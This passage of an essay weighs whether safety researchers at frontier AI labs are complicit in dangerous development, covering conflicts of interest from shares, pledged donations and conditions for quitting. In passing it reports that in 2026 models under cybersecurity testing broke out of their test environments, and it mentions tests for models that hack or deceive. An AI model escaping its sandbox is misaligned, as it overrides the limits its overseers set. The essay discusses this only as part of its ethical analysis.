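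Something similar may be happening now with automated alignment research. Labs hope that models will learn to align their successors, the plan Marks described. But a model that can design, run and interpret experiments on another model's motives can probably do the same for training efficiency. A safety researcher who makes models better at alignment research may therefore help bring about the recursive self-improvement that Amodei fears. A lab could reserve the models' time for safety, but the outcome would then depend on how managers divide computing power, and Leike's team at OpenAI had struggled to get its share.

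Whether the gain in safety is worth the lost time depends on how useful that time would have been. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new method cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points but brings superintelligence forward by a month. The method does good on balance only if an extra month of preparation would have cut the risk by less than 0.2 points. People who think alignment research has almost no chance of success, and that only a long pause can help, will expect the lost time to outweigh the gain in safety. Todd thinks the future is too uncertain to rely entirely on a pause, and wants some people to campaign for one while others prepare in case it never comes.

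### What the work is for

Safety projects differ in how much they help a lab go faster, and one project can have several of the following effects.

Safety work can make a release possible. The safety researcher in the test cases, for example, trains models to refuse dangerous requests. If the lab would have released the model anyway, the refusals are almost entirely beneficial. If the lab would have held the model back without them, the researcher helped cause the release and shares responsibility for any misuse the refusals fail to prevent.

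Some safety researchers look for dangers by testing whether a model can hack or deceive, or by studying its internal workings. The results help only if somebody acts on them, and engineers can use a test of a dangerous skill to improve the model's skill. The testing itself can also do harm. In 2026, models taking cybersecurity tests broke out of Irregular's test environments.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind after seven years because its leadership had made it harder to publish. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) argues that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe, so safety should not be a competitive advantage. He moved to Anthropic after more than twenty hours of conversations convinced him that its staff agreed. Published work can make even a careless rival's models safer, which weakens the complaint that safety research mainly benefits the researcher's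 employer. But the 2017 work on human feedback was also published, and it helped the whole industry speed up.

**Stopping a release** is the hardest kind of safety work to dismiss as advertising, because it costs the lab money. Rogero asks whether a lab can notice that its safety efforts are failing and stop scaling until it understands more, and thinks every major lab fails this test. OpenAI reportedly decided to shelve a version of Astra that had failed its safety tests, which is some evidence to the contrary, though holding back one model is much less than Rogero asks for. The power to stop a release is also only as useful as the tests used to decide, and Anthropic's pre-release checks did not show how reckless its models could be.

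### How the four accounts judge the safety researcher

Under the Catholic doctrine, most safety researchers are material cooperators if frontier development is reckless, and preventing a catastrophe is about as strong a proportionate reason as anyone could have. But this assumes they would be glad if the lab stopped, and some safety staff want their lab to win the race because they trust it more than its rivals. Their plan requires the lab to keep building, much as Christine's contract required the escorts to do their part. If building is wrong, they intend a wrong as a means to a good end, which Grisez would call formal cooperation. They can reply that building is not wrong for a careful lab with reckless rivals, but then they have to show that their lab lowers the risk.

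Remmelt's complaint about advertising is close to what theologians call scandal. A respected researcher who joins a lab may lead others to join it for worse reasons or to do more harmful work. Carlsmith's public criticism reduces that effect, but many people will hear only that he took the job.

Kutz holds safety researchers accountable for the whole project, as he does the engineer who trains the model. On Lepora and Goodin's view, a safety researcher's work could be complicit and still right, provided that nothing else would reduce the danger as much.

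A consequentialist would also examine that proviso most closely. The researcher has to do more good in the job than their replacement would, and more than they could do elsewhere. People who have been through the hiring process describe far more applicants than places, while 80,000 Hours says suitable people are hard to find. Both may be true if few applicants are good enough. A researcher whom the lab could easily replace might do more good at METR or a government institute. Someone with rare skills, whose replacement would worry less about the danger, has a much better case for staying.

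Under a professional code, much depends on what the researcher does with bad news. If a model fails a test and a manager asks the researcher to think about the launch date, the researcher is in the same position as Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering at Morton Thiokol, on the night before *Challenger* flew.

### Shares and pledged donations

Safety staff at a lab often own part of the company whose dangers they assess. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI would have to tell investors about their risks, perhaps including existential ones, before going public. Anthropic did so in November 2026. A researcher who finds a serious fault may therefore lower the value of their own savings.

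Carlsmith acknowledged this conflict when a critic pressed him. He decided to accept shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and to reconsider later. Another Anthropic employee said that shares barely affected their judgement compared with friendships, status and the fear of saying something wrong. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Friends may well matter more than shares, as the employee said, but at a lab both are usually reasons to stay.

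Some of the people who give advice also have ties to the labs. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that she owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon, who left before he received any Anthropic shares, told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That makes it easier to believe he is sincere, but his forecast could still be wrong.

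Pledging shares to charity only partly removes an employee's conflict of interest. According to an employee, Anthropic adds three shares for every one that its early staff pledge, on up to half of their holdings. Suppose someone with $10 million in shares pledges half. The charities can expect $20 million, including $15 million from the company. If Anthropic then stops training new models and its share price halves, the employee loses $2.5 million, rather than the $5 million they would have lost without the pledge, but the charities lose $10 million. The pledge therefore weakens the employee's selfish reason to want the lab to keep training new models, but it also gives them more of a charitable reason to want this.

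Paying safety staff the same amount in cash instead of shares would work better. Carlsmith is unsure about expecting them to turn down shares without compensation, because safety jobs would then pay much less than capability jobs, and good researchers who care about money might choose capability work.

### Conditions for quitting

People can decide before they join what would make them leave. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Todd suggests writing these commitments down and making them to friends who are willing to be blunt, because standards tend to slip gradually. Carlini committed to Anthropic for only a year, after which he would reconsider. He had also considered founding a nonprofit, but a lab job was easier to leave.

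One Anthropic employee has published some of the conditions under which they would quit: if they came to think the company was bad for the world on balance, if it abolished the trust that oversees it without a good replacement, or if it seriously violated its safety policy or misled the public. They also promised not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. The condition about the trust is the most useful, because a friend could check whether it had happened. The first condition depends on the employee's own judgement, which they would have to make after years among people who think Anthropic isn't bad for the world.

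However, a researcher who promises to leave when a model passes a certain test may end up leaving when they are most needed. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, said he could not name a level of capability at which he would halt development if he ran a lab. He would want to know how well the safeguards worked, whether the model showed signs of malice and, in doubtful cases, what a pause would achieve. The researcher could instead promise to stop and consult people outside the company when the model passes the test, and to leave unless those people agree there is a good reason to stay.

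The blogger lovkush argues that lab staff, especially those who fear a catastrophe or signed *Pacing the Frontier*, are obliged to say publicly and regularly where their red lines are and whether they would leave if the lab crossed them. A public promise is more embarrassing to break than a private one. If fifty researchers announced that they would leave over the same red line, managers would also know in advance how many staff they could lose by crossing it. One person who quits by surprise gives them no chance to reconsider.

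Leaving a lab need not end a person's influence, either. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells frontier staff that their influence "may disappear soon" and gives three examples of people from OpenAI who used theirs. Two of them had left the company. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded a group that forecasts the future of AI.

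Staff could also make their promises depend on one another. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a pledge to stop capability work for a set number of months that would take effect only if enough employees at every frontier lab signed it. Nobody would have to stop while less careful rivals continued, but the staff of a single lab could block the pledge by not signing. Those who stopped could take a holiday or move to safety projects. The safety researcher could therefore sign and carry on much as before, while the training engineer would have to stop their current work.
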